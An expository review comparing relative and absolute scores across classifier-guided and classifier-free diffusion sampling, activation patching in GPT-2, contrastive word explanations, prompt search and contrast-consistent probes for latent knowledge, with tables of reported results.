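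The face reconstruction results are less clear. Saturation accounts for part of cross-entropy's disadvantage, since using a margin instead narrows the gap with the logit in every comparison on a single network. The logit did better still, which is consistent with rival suppression, but only one experiment shows this, and none of the face studies recorded the logits of the target and its rivals separately. They also didn't test the log-odds, which rank images exactly as cross-entropy does but don't saturate near a probability of 1. If the log-odds did as well as the logit on the same faces, rival suppression would no longer be needed to explain the gap.

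## Steering image generators with a classifier

In the face reconstructions, a generator kept each image realistic while the search raised one person's score. Classifier guidance also uses a generator for realism and a classifier for the target, but the classifier steers the image while the generator is still forming it. The guidance normally uses the log-probability of the wanted class. This relative score is the correct one in theory, but in one experiment the images improved when the other classes had less weight in it.

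### Adding a classifier's gradient at each denoising step

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes a fixed process that gradually adds noise to a training image until only noise is left, and a model that learns to reverse it. Given a noisy image, the model estimates the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more probable. This direction is the gradient of log p(image), where p(image) is the density of images with that much noise. (Researchers call this gradient the "score", which is different from a classifier's score.) To generate an image, the model starts from random noise and takes many small steps of this kind, often 250.

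To get a picture of a particular class, the sampler adds a second gradient at every step. Makarov and Gerkmann (2026), in *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation*, derive it from Bayes' rule and use it to generate spoken digits:

guided direction = gradient of log p(image) + s × gradient of log p(class given image)

The diffusion model supplies the first term, and a classifier, usually one trained on noisy images, supplies the second. With the strength s set to 1, the steps should lead to ordinary images of the class. Practitioners usually set s higher, which makes the class more obvious but the images less varied.

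The classifier's term has an absolute part and a relative part:

gradient of log p(class given image) = gradient of the target's logit − gradient of log Σ exp(logits)

If the logits were log-densities, the subtracted term would equal the gradient of log p(image), which the diffusion model already supplies. At strength 1 the two would cancel, leaving only the gradient of the target's logit, so the subtraction would do no harm. Real logits needn't be log-densities, so the classifier may subtract something quite different from what the diffusion model adds.

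### Weakening the rivals' term

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, varied how much the rivals' term counts. (This is a different Ma from the one who studied imbalanced gradients.) They multiplied the logits inside the sum by a number T, which they call a temperature:

score = target's logit − log Σ exp(T × logit)

With T = 1 this is the log-probability. With T = 0 the sum is a constant, so only the target's logit matters.

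They judged the results by FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. To compute it, researchers run real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photos, and record the activations in a late layer. They then compare the averages and covariances of the two sets of activations. For a single activation, the formula would be

FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

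Unrealistic images tend to shift the mean, and images that are too alike reduce the spread, so either fault raises FID. The usual version pools all classes and doesn't measure whether an image meant to show a ladybug actually shows one. FID also depends on the number of images, so scores from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

Ma and colleagues generated 10,000 ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels at each temperature, guided by a publicly available ResNet:

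| Temperature of the rivals' term | FID |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (log-probability) | 6.20 |
| 0.8 | 5.62 |
| 0.7 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.27 |
| 0.3 | 5.30 |

Weakening the relative term clearly helped, but the best setting tested kept part of it. The difference in results between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.3 is too small to mean much, and the comparison doesn't include a temperature of 0, which would use the plain logit.

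For the textbook photo, halving the temperature mainly strengthens the upward pull on the target logit, chicken, which grows from 0.31 to 0.74. The downward pull on the cat logit falls from 0.21 to 0.14, and the one on the dog logit stays at about 0.10.

The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because a lower temperature also reduces saturation. At a temperature of 0.5, about half of the target's logit gradient remains even when its probability is close to 1. Ma and colleagues' pictures fit this account. The gradient of the log-probability faded over the last 50 of the 250 steps, while the gradient at 0.5 showed the outline of a dog more and more clearly. The lower temperature also lengthens the gradient, which strengthens the guidance, and Ma and colleagues don't mention tuning the strength separately for each temperature. Using the log-odds, or rescaling every gradient to the same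 length, would have separated these effects from the effect of the rivals.

Ma and colleagues did rescale the gradient for another diffusion model, EDM, where they set the temperature to 0 and so used the plain logit. This guidance improved FID from 2.35 to 2.22, measured on 50,000 smaller images. An absolute score can therefore guide a generator successfully, but they report no other temperature for EDM, so it's unknown whether a relative score would have done better.

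### What the two gradients point at

Ma and colleagues explain their result with a mixture of Gaussian classes. Suppose that each class follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and that the target's centre is μ and class j's centre is μⱼ. The log-density of the target class at an image x has the gradient μ − x, which points straight at the centre of the class. The same holds for every other class, so subtracting the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities, gives

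gradient of log p(class given image) = Σ over rivals of pⱼ × (μ − μⱼ)

The terms in x cancel, so the image affects the direction only through the probabilities pⱼ. The direction is a combination of the vectors from each rival's centre to the target's. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would move the image away from its target. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with the correct sign.

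One of their examples has three equally common classes in a plane, centred on (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). An image at the centre of the third class is the most typical of that class, so the gradient of the class's log-density is zero there. But the classifier gives the third class a probability of only 69% at that point, and the gradient of the log-probability is (0, −0.46), which points directly away from the other two classes, towards images that are rarer but easier to classify. The same thing happens in the one-dimensional density example, which has fewer classes.

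Ma and colleagues conclude that the relative gradient can point into regions of low density. That's correct for the classifier's term alone, but a sampler also follows the diffusion model. For these Gaussian classes the two together give

guided direction = (μ − x) + (s − 1) × Σ over rivals of pⱼ × (μ − μⱼ)

When the strength s is 1, the second part disappears and the sampler moves toward the centre of the class. The second part pushes it away from the rival classes only when s is greater than 1. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model had already received the class label, so it supplied the first part without the classifier, and any guidance from the classifier added extra strength. This may be why a weaker term for the rival classes worked better.

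### Why strong guidance overshoots

A strength s above 1 is meant to produce images with a density proportional to p(image) × p(class given image)ˢ. This favours images that a classifier would label confidently, but still accounts for how common they are. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proved that guided sampling produces a different distribution from this one, even with perfect models.

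The main example has two classes that don't overlap, such as numbers between 1 and 2 and numbers between −2 and −1. As guidance toward the first class gets stronger, the samples collect near 2, the edge farthest from the other class. Guidance shouldn't have this effect, because p(class given image) is 1 throughout the first class, and raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1.

The cause is the noise. The sampler uses the classifier at every noise level, and noisy members of the two classes do overlap. A noisy value of 0.5 could have come from either class, while a noisy value of 3 almost certainly came from the positive one. The probability of the positive class therefore rises steadily with distance from the negative class, and its gradient points outwards. Chidambaram and colleagues show that guidance adds a push which, apart from a factor that depends on the noise level, equals

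(s − 1) × probability of the other class × (expected clean image if the target is right − expected clean image if the other class is right)

The last factor always points from the other class towards the target. The push is strong while the sample might still belong to the wrong class and fades once that becomes unlikely. By then, a strongly guided sample has moved well past its class. Ordinary denoising pulls it back, but the process ends soon after the sample reaches the outer edge of the class, so it gets no further in.

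In the density example, the two overlapping classes are centred on −1 and +1. Without extra guidance, the median of the samples from the right-hand class would be 1. At a guidance strength of 4, the median should be about 1.5, but solving the equation for guided sampling gives about 2.3. Guidance therefore moves the median more than twice as far from the class centre as intended.

Overshooting also makes a diffusion model's own errors worse. The model learns from noisy versions of real images, so it can be badly wrong in regions where such images are rare without much increase in its training error. Strong guidance sends samples through those regions. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case in which a tiny average error leaves nearly every sample outside both classes. Their proofs require extremely large guidance strengths, so the claim that this happens in practice depends on their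 experiments.

In those experiments, they generated handwritten digits and tracked the average path along the line from the other digits to the chosen one. At high strengths the path swung out and came back, as the theory predicts. The digits looked best at a strength of 4, the highest they tried at which the path didn't swing back. For ImageNet photos of tigers, the path didn't swing back even at 25, probably because the classes aren't cleanly separated. But the images moved farther from the other classes as the strength grew, and above 5 some pixel values fell outside the valid range.

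Wu and colleagues studied two broader measures for mixtures of Gaussians: the classifier's confidence in the target class and the variety of the samples. They proved that guidance never reduces the confidence if the class centres lie in roughly perpendicular directions from a common point, and that this condition is unnecessary with two classes. The confidence approaches 1 as the guidance strength grows. They also proved that guidance never increases the entropy of the samples, which measures how spread out the samples are.

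These results agree with those of Chidambaram and colleagues, and together they show why confidence is a poor guide to quality. In the example with separate classes, every member of the target class already has a confidence of 1, so confidence doesn't change as samples drift to the edge. Wu and colleagues also describe a different failure, in which strong guidance towards the middle of three classes in a row can split that class into two clusters. This is plausibly because the push back towards the middle overshoots when the sampler takes finite steps.

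### Accurate classifiers with misleading gradients

So far we have assumed that the classifier's probabilities are exact. Training with cross-entropy fits only the probabilities, but guidance uses their gradients. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) asked when a low cross-entropy also guarantees good gradients.

A low cross-entropy does not by itself guarantee that a classifier's gradient is accurate. Sahu and colleagues took the true probabilities for a problem with 50 input features and added a fine ripple, much like the one Srinivas and Fleuret had added to a loss. They measured the error in the probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. As they made the ripple finer and shallower, this error fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, while the mean squared error of the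 gradient rose from about 4 to 300.

The added noise smooths the true probabilities. If the classifier is equally smooth and the error in its probabilities is ε², the squared error of its gradient is at most roughly ε times the number of input dimensions. Making this bound ten times smaller therefore requires an error in the probabilities a hundred times smaller. Sahu and colleagues proved that no better rate is possible in general. They also caution that typical deep networks may not meet some of their conditions.

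They then trained two classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in their activation functions, the simple non-linear functions between a network's layers. One used smooth functions and the other functions with sharp corners. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their cross-entropies were almost identical. When each guided a diffusion model, a separate classifier recognized more of the digits generated with the smooth classifier.

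Ma and colleagues had found a similar effect on ImageNet, where replacing their ResNet's activation function with a smoother one reduced FID from 7.17 to 6.61 without any change to the rivals' term. The replacement also brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy, so smoothness may not be the only cause of the improvement. Some bad guidance therefore comes from rough gradients, which could affect a logit as much as a probability.

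### Guidance without a classifier

Most image generators now use classifier-free guidance, which needs no logits. During training, developers randomly remove the class label from some examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. The sampler then combines the network's two estimates:

guided direction = direction without the label + s × (direction with the label − direction without it)

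By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is the gradient of log p(class given image). Wu and colleagues confirm that the two kinds of guidance are identical if all the estimates are exact. Classifier-free guidance is therefore also relative, since it favours images that are more probable given the class than they are overall.

Guidance can greatly improve generated images. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a guidance strength of 1.5 reduced the FID of the generator DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27 on ImageNet. A perfect model would already reproduce the distribution of real images at strength 1, and any greater strength would distort that distribution, so the gain must come from correcting the model's errors.

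One explanation is that the estimate without the label is worse than the one with it. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan et al., 2026) points out that generators produce much poorer images without a label. The difference between the two estimates then includes the difference between a good model and a crude one, and moving further in that direction can remove some of the crude model's faults. A related technique, autoguidance, supports this view. It replaces the estimate without the label with one from a weaker model that also receives the label. This still improves the images, even though both estimates are for the same class and the comparison involves no rival classes.

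Pfrommer and colleagues worked out the consequences in a simplified setting. Images with the label form several equally wide clusters, all at the same distance from a common centre. The crude model sees only a single blob at that centre, no wider than one of the clusters. A strength of s then has two effects:

- It moves each cluster's centre s times as far from the common centre, which exaggerates the features of that cluster.
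- It gives more weight to images near the one that the sampler would produce from all-zero noise, which reduces variety.

The second effect has a limit, so the samples never collapse to a single image.

They tested this on the image generator FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts that left one feature open, such as whether the subject faces left or right. Without guidance, each option appeared about half the time. As guidance strength increased, the option shown in the zero-noise image became more common, but some variety remained. They removed only the coarse patterns from the noise, because starting from exactly zero often produced defective images. The results support their account of what guidance does to the samples. They are weaker evidence that guidance helps because the model is crude. Testing that would require improving the model without labels and checking whether the benefit of guidance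 shrinks, which Pfrommer and colleagues suggest it might.

Guidance also helps some images more than others. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) shows that guidance reduces the average of 1 divided by the classifier's probability, though it doesn't raise that probability for every sample. The value being averaged is 100 for an image with a probability of 1%, but only about 1.1 for one with 90%. The average can therefore fall a lot when guidance raises a few very low probabilities, even if some high ones drop slightly.

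### Choosing the strength

The best strength depends on the measure. Pfrommer and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that FID is best at low strengths, while the Inception Score, which rewards confident labels, keeps rising as strength increases. At high strengths, colours often become oversaturated, as *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) also notes.

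One remedy is to vary the guidance strength during sampling. Ma and colleagues found that their ResNet's confidence was more reliable than a specially trained classifier's while the images were still very noisy. They therefore added extra guidance that peaked halfway through sampling, and FID improved from 5.57 to 5.24. Chidambaram and colleagues instead suggest using the highest strength at which the samples don't swing out and back or, for complex photos, the highest at which pixel values stay within the valid range.

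Measures that depend on a classifier can overstate the benefit of guidance. Makarov and Gerkmann guided a standard diffusion model of spoken digits at a strength of 3. They computed FID with a network trained to recognize the same kind of recordings, and it improved from 0.17 to 0.03. A similar distance based on a general audio network got slightly worse, from 0.74 to 0.82. Predicted speech quality rose from 3.06 to 3.25, so the guided recordings improved in some respects, but by much less than the fall in FID suggests.

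## Contrastive probes of image and language models

Some questions about a network are comparisons, such as why a language model predicted one word rather than another, or which images make two classifiers disagree. A relative score suits these questions, but it doesn't show how high either option scores on its own.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, generated images that one classifier assigns to a class and another does not. They maximized

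score = probability of the class under classifier A − probability of the class under classifier B

The search starts from the image Stable Diffusion generates for the prompt "a photograph of a [class name]". It then adjusts the generator's starting noise and text input.

The score is relative in two ways. Each probability compares the class with the other classes in one network, and the subtraction compares the two networks. Probabilities make sense here because logits have no fixed zero, so logits from two networks aren't directly comparable.

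In one experiment, classifier A was adversarially trained and classifier B was an ordinary network of the same design. Both usually recognized the starting images with high confidence, so a large increase in the score required B's probability to fall. The search made the objects smooth and cartoon-like but kept their shapes. A's confidence rose, and B's fell to zero. The images show that A can recognize these objects by shape with little texture, and that B can't. Most of the score came from B's loss of confidence, so the images aren't evidence of what A responds to most strongly.

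CLIP can classify a photo by comparing it with the text of each class name. Augustin and colleagues found mistakes in its labels by searching for images on which it disagreed with ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Similar photos from the web produced the same errors. CLIP also labels 14% of ImageNet's validation photos of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

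These checks were necessary because the score doesn't show which classifier is wrong. One search, for images that ConvNeXt would label "goblet" and another classifier would not, produced empty wine glasses, which the other classifier labeled "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong because ImageNet has no class for wine glasses. The size of the score is also ambiguous, because a score of 0.5 could come from probabilities of 100% and 50% or of 50% and 0%.

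To study single neurons, they switched to an absolute objective, the neuron's activation. Four neurons that all seemed to respond to water each responded most to a different kind of water, and none responded strongly to the images made for the other three. They compared the neurons only after the searches, so each image still showed what one neuron responds to. They also altered a photo of a fiddler crab to raise or lower the activation of a neuron that an earlier study had marked as misleading. Raising it added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, even though the crab itself hardly did.

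### Copying activations from one run to another

In language models, researchers often look for the parts of the network that favour one answer over another. Activation patching does this by copying internal activations from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes it with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
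2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and see whether the output moves towards "Paris".

Repeating the third step for many layers and positions shows where the model holds the information that separates the two prompts.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a form of patching to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and the likely wrong answer is John. They traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some of these heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, lower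 the logit of the name they attend to, which hurts performance on this task.

They measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. This corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, so much of the remaining probability presumably went to words that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures are compatible if the lower one counts only sentences in which the right name scored higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

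Wang and colleagues also added a sentence that mentioned one of the two people again, and the two measures reacted differently:

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Giver mentioned again | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Recipient mentioned again | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Mentioning the giver again raised the correct name's probability by ten percentage points but hardly changed the logit difference between it and the rival name, so the gain was mainly relative to other words. Mentioning the recipient again cut the logit difference by about two thirds but the probability by only about a quarter.

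### How a logit difference can mislead

A small example with invented logits shows what each measure can miss. Suppose the saved activations come from a sentence whose answer is Mary, and the patched run uses a sentence whose answer is John. The table groups all other words in the vocabulary into a single option.

| Patch | Mary's logit | John's logit | Other words' logit | Logit difference | Log-probability of Mary | Probability of Mary |
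|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3.35 | 3.5% |
| Raises Mary | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.86 | 42% |
| Lowers John | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.24 | 11% |
| Raises both names | 2 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −3.09 | 4.5% |
| Raises everything | 2 | 5 | 4 | −3 | −3.35 | 3.5% |

Suppose also that the logit difference in the Mary sentence is +3. Researchers usually rescale the measure so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The patch that lowers John's logit takes the difference from −3 to 0 and scores 0.5, the same as the patch that raises Mary's. But the first patch leaves Mary's logit unchanged, and the model now gives 79% of the probability to words other than the two names.

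Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. The run that receives the patch usually starts with the wrong answer highly probable, so indiscriminate damage tends to make that answer less probable. They advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers.

Researchers also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the John sentence into the Mary sentence, to find out which components the right answer depends on. This doesn't expose the problem. If the damage again leaves the two names with equal logits, the difference falls from +3 to 0, and the same component seems both half sufficient and half necessary for the right answer.

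A fall in the wrong name's logit can also come from a specific mechanism rather than damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. Because John appears twice, this component increases Mary's lead by lowering John's logit. Recording the two logits separately shows that John's fell, but further tests are needed to tell whether a specific mechanism or general damage caused the fall.

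The other measures have weaknesses too. Mary's log-probability also rises when John's logit falls, as the table shows, and it rises little once Mary is the top answer. Mary's logit doesn't depend on John's, but it rises by 2 in each of the last two rows, even though the patch in the last row doesn't change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the plain logit tends to work in practice, especially if the software keeps the average logit at zero. Keeping the average at zero in effect makes the logit a relative score.

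The effect of a patch on the probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference doesn't have this problem. Each component adds to a running total from which the model computes the logits, so a component that contributes +1 to the difference usually does so whatever the others contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but recommend computing several.

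One alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole output with that of the Mary sentence. In the example, it falls from 2.01 without a patch to 0.41 when the patch raises Mary's logit, but only to 1.01 when the patch lowers John's. It can thus distinguish two patches with the same logit difference, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to either name.

### What changes when the measure changes

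Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared these measures on real models. They repeated the search for important heads in GPT-2 small and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. They found both negative name movers with the logit difference, but only one with the probability.

The right name's average probability was already 3% before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. A harmful head had to lower it by 2.7 points to count as found, so the head that lowered it by 2.2 was missed. In a further test on sentences with three unrelated names, the original right name had a probability of only 0.05%. The logit difference still revealed both negative name movers there, but the probability revealed neither. This is again saturation near 0, which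 hides components that work against the right answer.

The choice of measure also affected where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, seemed to retrieve facts. Zhang and Nanda compared patches at the last token of a landmark's name with patches at its middle tokens. When they swapped one landmark for another, the last token had 4.33 times as much effect by probability but only 1.22 times as much by logit difference. When they added random noise to the name instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability, but the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

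Nobody knows the correct ratio, so we can't tell from these numbers which measure is better. Zhang and Nanda argue for the logit difference partly from the missed heads and partly from a thought experiment in which one head raises the logits of all names. That head matters for the sentence but not for the choice between Mary and John, and the logit difference leaves it out.

A logit difference can also hide errors that cancel. Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads by replacing the activations of all the other heads with averages, and the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. A simpler set came within 0.1, even though it left out heads that the model uses, namely the negative name movers and the backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers stop working. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that finding half of the helpful components and none of the harmful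 ones can seem to recover a model's full performance.

More recent work uses both combined and separate scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) defines the effect of a patch as the change in the logit difference. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) scores each reading of an idiom separately, by the total probability of the continuations that fit it. If a patch widens the figurative reading's lead, the two scores show whether that reading became more probable or the literal one less probable. Both scores are still softmax probabilities, so either can fall because some other continuation became more probable.

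### Explaining one word against another

Patching is used to find important components inside a model, and a related method is used to find which words in the prompt influenced the prediction. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations often point to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking".

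Yin and Neubig therefore chose a rival word, which they called a foil, and explained the difference between the two outputs. Compared with "crying", "barking" owes most to the word "dog". Compared with "walking", it owes most to "stop". They adapted three existing methods in this way. The simplest to follow removes one word of the prompt at a time:

importance of a word = fall in the target's output when the word is removed − fall in the foil's output when the word is removed

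Anything that raises both outputs equally cancels out. But "dog" can get a high value either because it raises the output for "barking" or because it lowers the output for "crying", and the formula doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The first tests used sentences in which a known word determines which next word is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" and rules out "herself". Contrastive explanations generally ranked the determining word higher than ordinary explanations did, and the ordinary ones sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage tended to be greater when the determining word was further from the predicted word.

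In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. Yin and Neubig chose the examples so that GPT-2 was right half the time, and collected 4,000 guesses.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% | not applicable |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
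| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Word removal | 63.12% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Word removal, contrastive | 64.62% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

The contrast added about 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy of each method. Yin and Neubig report that these gains were statistically significant, but they are small, and even with the best explanation the students were wrong about a third of the time. The test also suits contrastive explanations, because the students had to choose between two given words. It doesn't show whether such explanations would help someone judge how probable "barking" was in absolute terms.

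An explanation can also depend on the choice of foil. Yin and Neubig compared common words with 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils that gave similar explanations. For the target "he", one group consisted of female pronouns. GPT-2 thus seems to use similar evidence to rule out related words, and an explanation based on one foil may not apply to a foil from another group.

### Prompts found by a search

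A search can look for a prompt that makes a chosen word likely, instead of explaining an existing prompt. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, by Cooper and Watkins, presented such a method in 2023, though the post is better known for its list of strange tokens that make GPT-2 and GPT-3 malfunction. Cooper, who also publishes as Jessica Rumbelow, wrote in a comment that for longer completions the code can maximize the mean probability of the target tokens, one for each position in the completion.

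This objective is relative, like any softmax probability, and averaging the token probabilities adds another weakness. If a completion has two tokens, probabilities of 100% and 0% have the same mean as 50% and 50%, but the model would never produce the first completion and would produce the second a quarter of the time. The mean of the log-probabilities differs between these cases, because it falls without limit as either probability approaches zero.

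Thompson and colleagues maximized a margin for words. For the target "dog", they found a prompt ending in "quickly startle a" that had a margin of −1.58. Changing the last word to "your" raised the margin to 0.97. This change may have made "dog" more likely, since people often write about their dogs, or it may have ruled out other words that often follow "a". The paper gives only the margin, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

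For neurons, they maximized the activation itself, which is an absolute objective. One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and even to the misspelling "exmaple". The search also found combinations such as "ie for example", which rarely occur in ordinary text but activate the neuron more strongly than a single such phrase does.

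No softmax connects this neuron to rivals, so rival suppression can't explain the result. But the highest activation shows only part of what the neuron responds to, since many unrelated prompts also produce activations below 5. The search was also unreliable, because the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs.

### A statement and its negation

The methods so far explain a model's output or try to change it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) instead looked inside the model for a representation of what is true, which might exist even when the output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no correct answers for training and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

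For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. The clearest difference between the two sets of activations is simply which word comes last. To remove it, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A small classifier called a probe then computed a weighted sum of each version's activations and turned it into a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for each question is

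loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which answer means "Yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

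On average over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained considerably more information than the unsupervised probe extracted.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This badly misled only one model, UnifiedQA. Its output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This supports their claim that a probe can find information that the output doesn't reveal.

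### Other features that fit the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, but the probe's answers reveal only whether a question mentions an animal. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

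The proof shows that such a probe is possible, but not that training will find it or that a weighted sum of activations can compute it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in practice with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each pair of texts contained the same review, labelled "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest.

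With the added words, accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The outcome depended on a probe's random initialization. Two standard methods that do not use the consistency rule, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also detected the added words.

The theorem's probe detects a combination of the label and the final word. It gives a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". Subtracting the average for each label doesn't remove this combination. A probe that only detected "Banana" would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get the same probability.

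A second experiment was more realistic. Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt that introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews, and stated her opinion, which they chose at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe could succeed by checking whether her stated opinion matched the label at the end, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents Alice's beliefs. A model trained to follow instructions gave similarly clear results only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

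In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the final example, but explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies, while the two standard methods remained accurate. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a probe on the correct answers. It worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained information about which answers were correct.

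This failure differs from rival suppression, in which the score compares the right options but rises because the rival fell. Recording the two sides separately can expose rival suppression. With contrast-consistent search, however, a probe can bring the loss close to zero by producing one probability near 1 and the other near 0 while responding to the wrong property, so looking at p⁺ and p⁻ separately reveals nothing wrong. The loss does give some protection against one-sided changes. If both probabilities start at 50%, lowering only the negation's probability can at best halve the loss, and bringing it to zero requires the statement's probability to rise to 1.

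Detecting that a probe tracks the wrong property requires different data, in which that property no longer coincides with truth. Patching also depends on the choice of data, because it finds whatever differs between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the giver's name in the sentences they gave GPT-2 small, they missed most of the name movers. When they instead changed the first mention and the recipient's name, nearly all the variants of patching they tried found all three name movers.

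Burns (2022) had offered one answer to such objections in a post on how the method could fit into AI alignment work. If only a few features behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

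They also question how much the consistency rule contributes. In their tests, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They cite Emmons, who estimated from Burns and colleagues' results that principal component analysis was 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. Most of the benefit may therefore come from comparing a statement with its negation rather than from the loss.

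*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster. If one cluster contains the "Banana" texts and another the "Shed" texts, this removes the combination that misled the probes. But if the clusters happened to separate positive reviews from negative ones, it would also remove the wanted feature.

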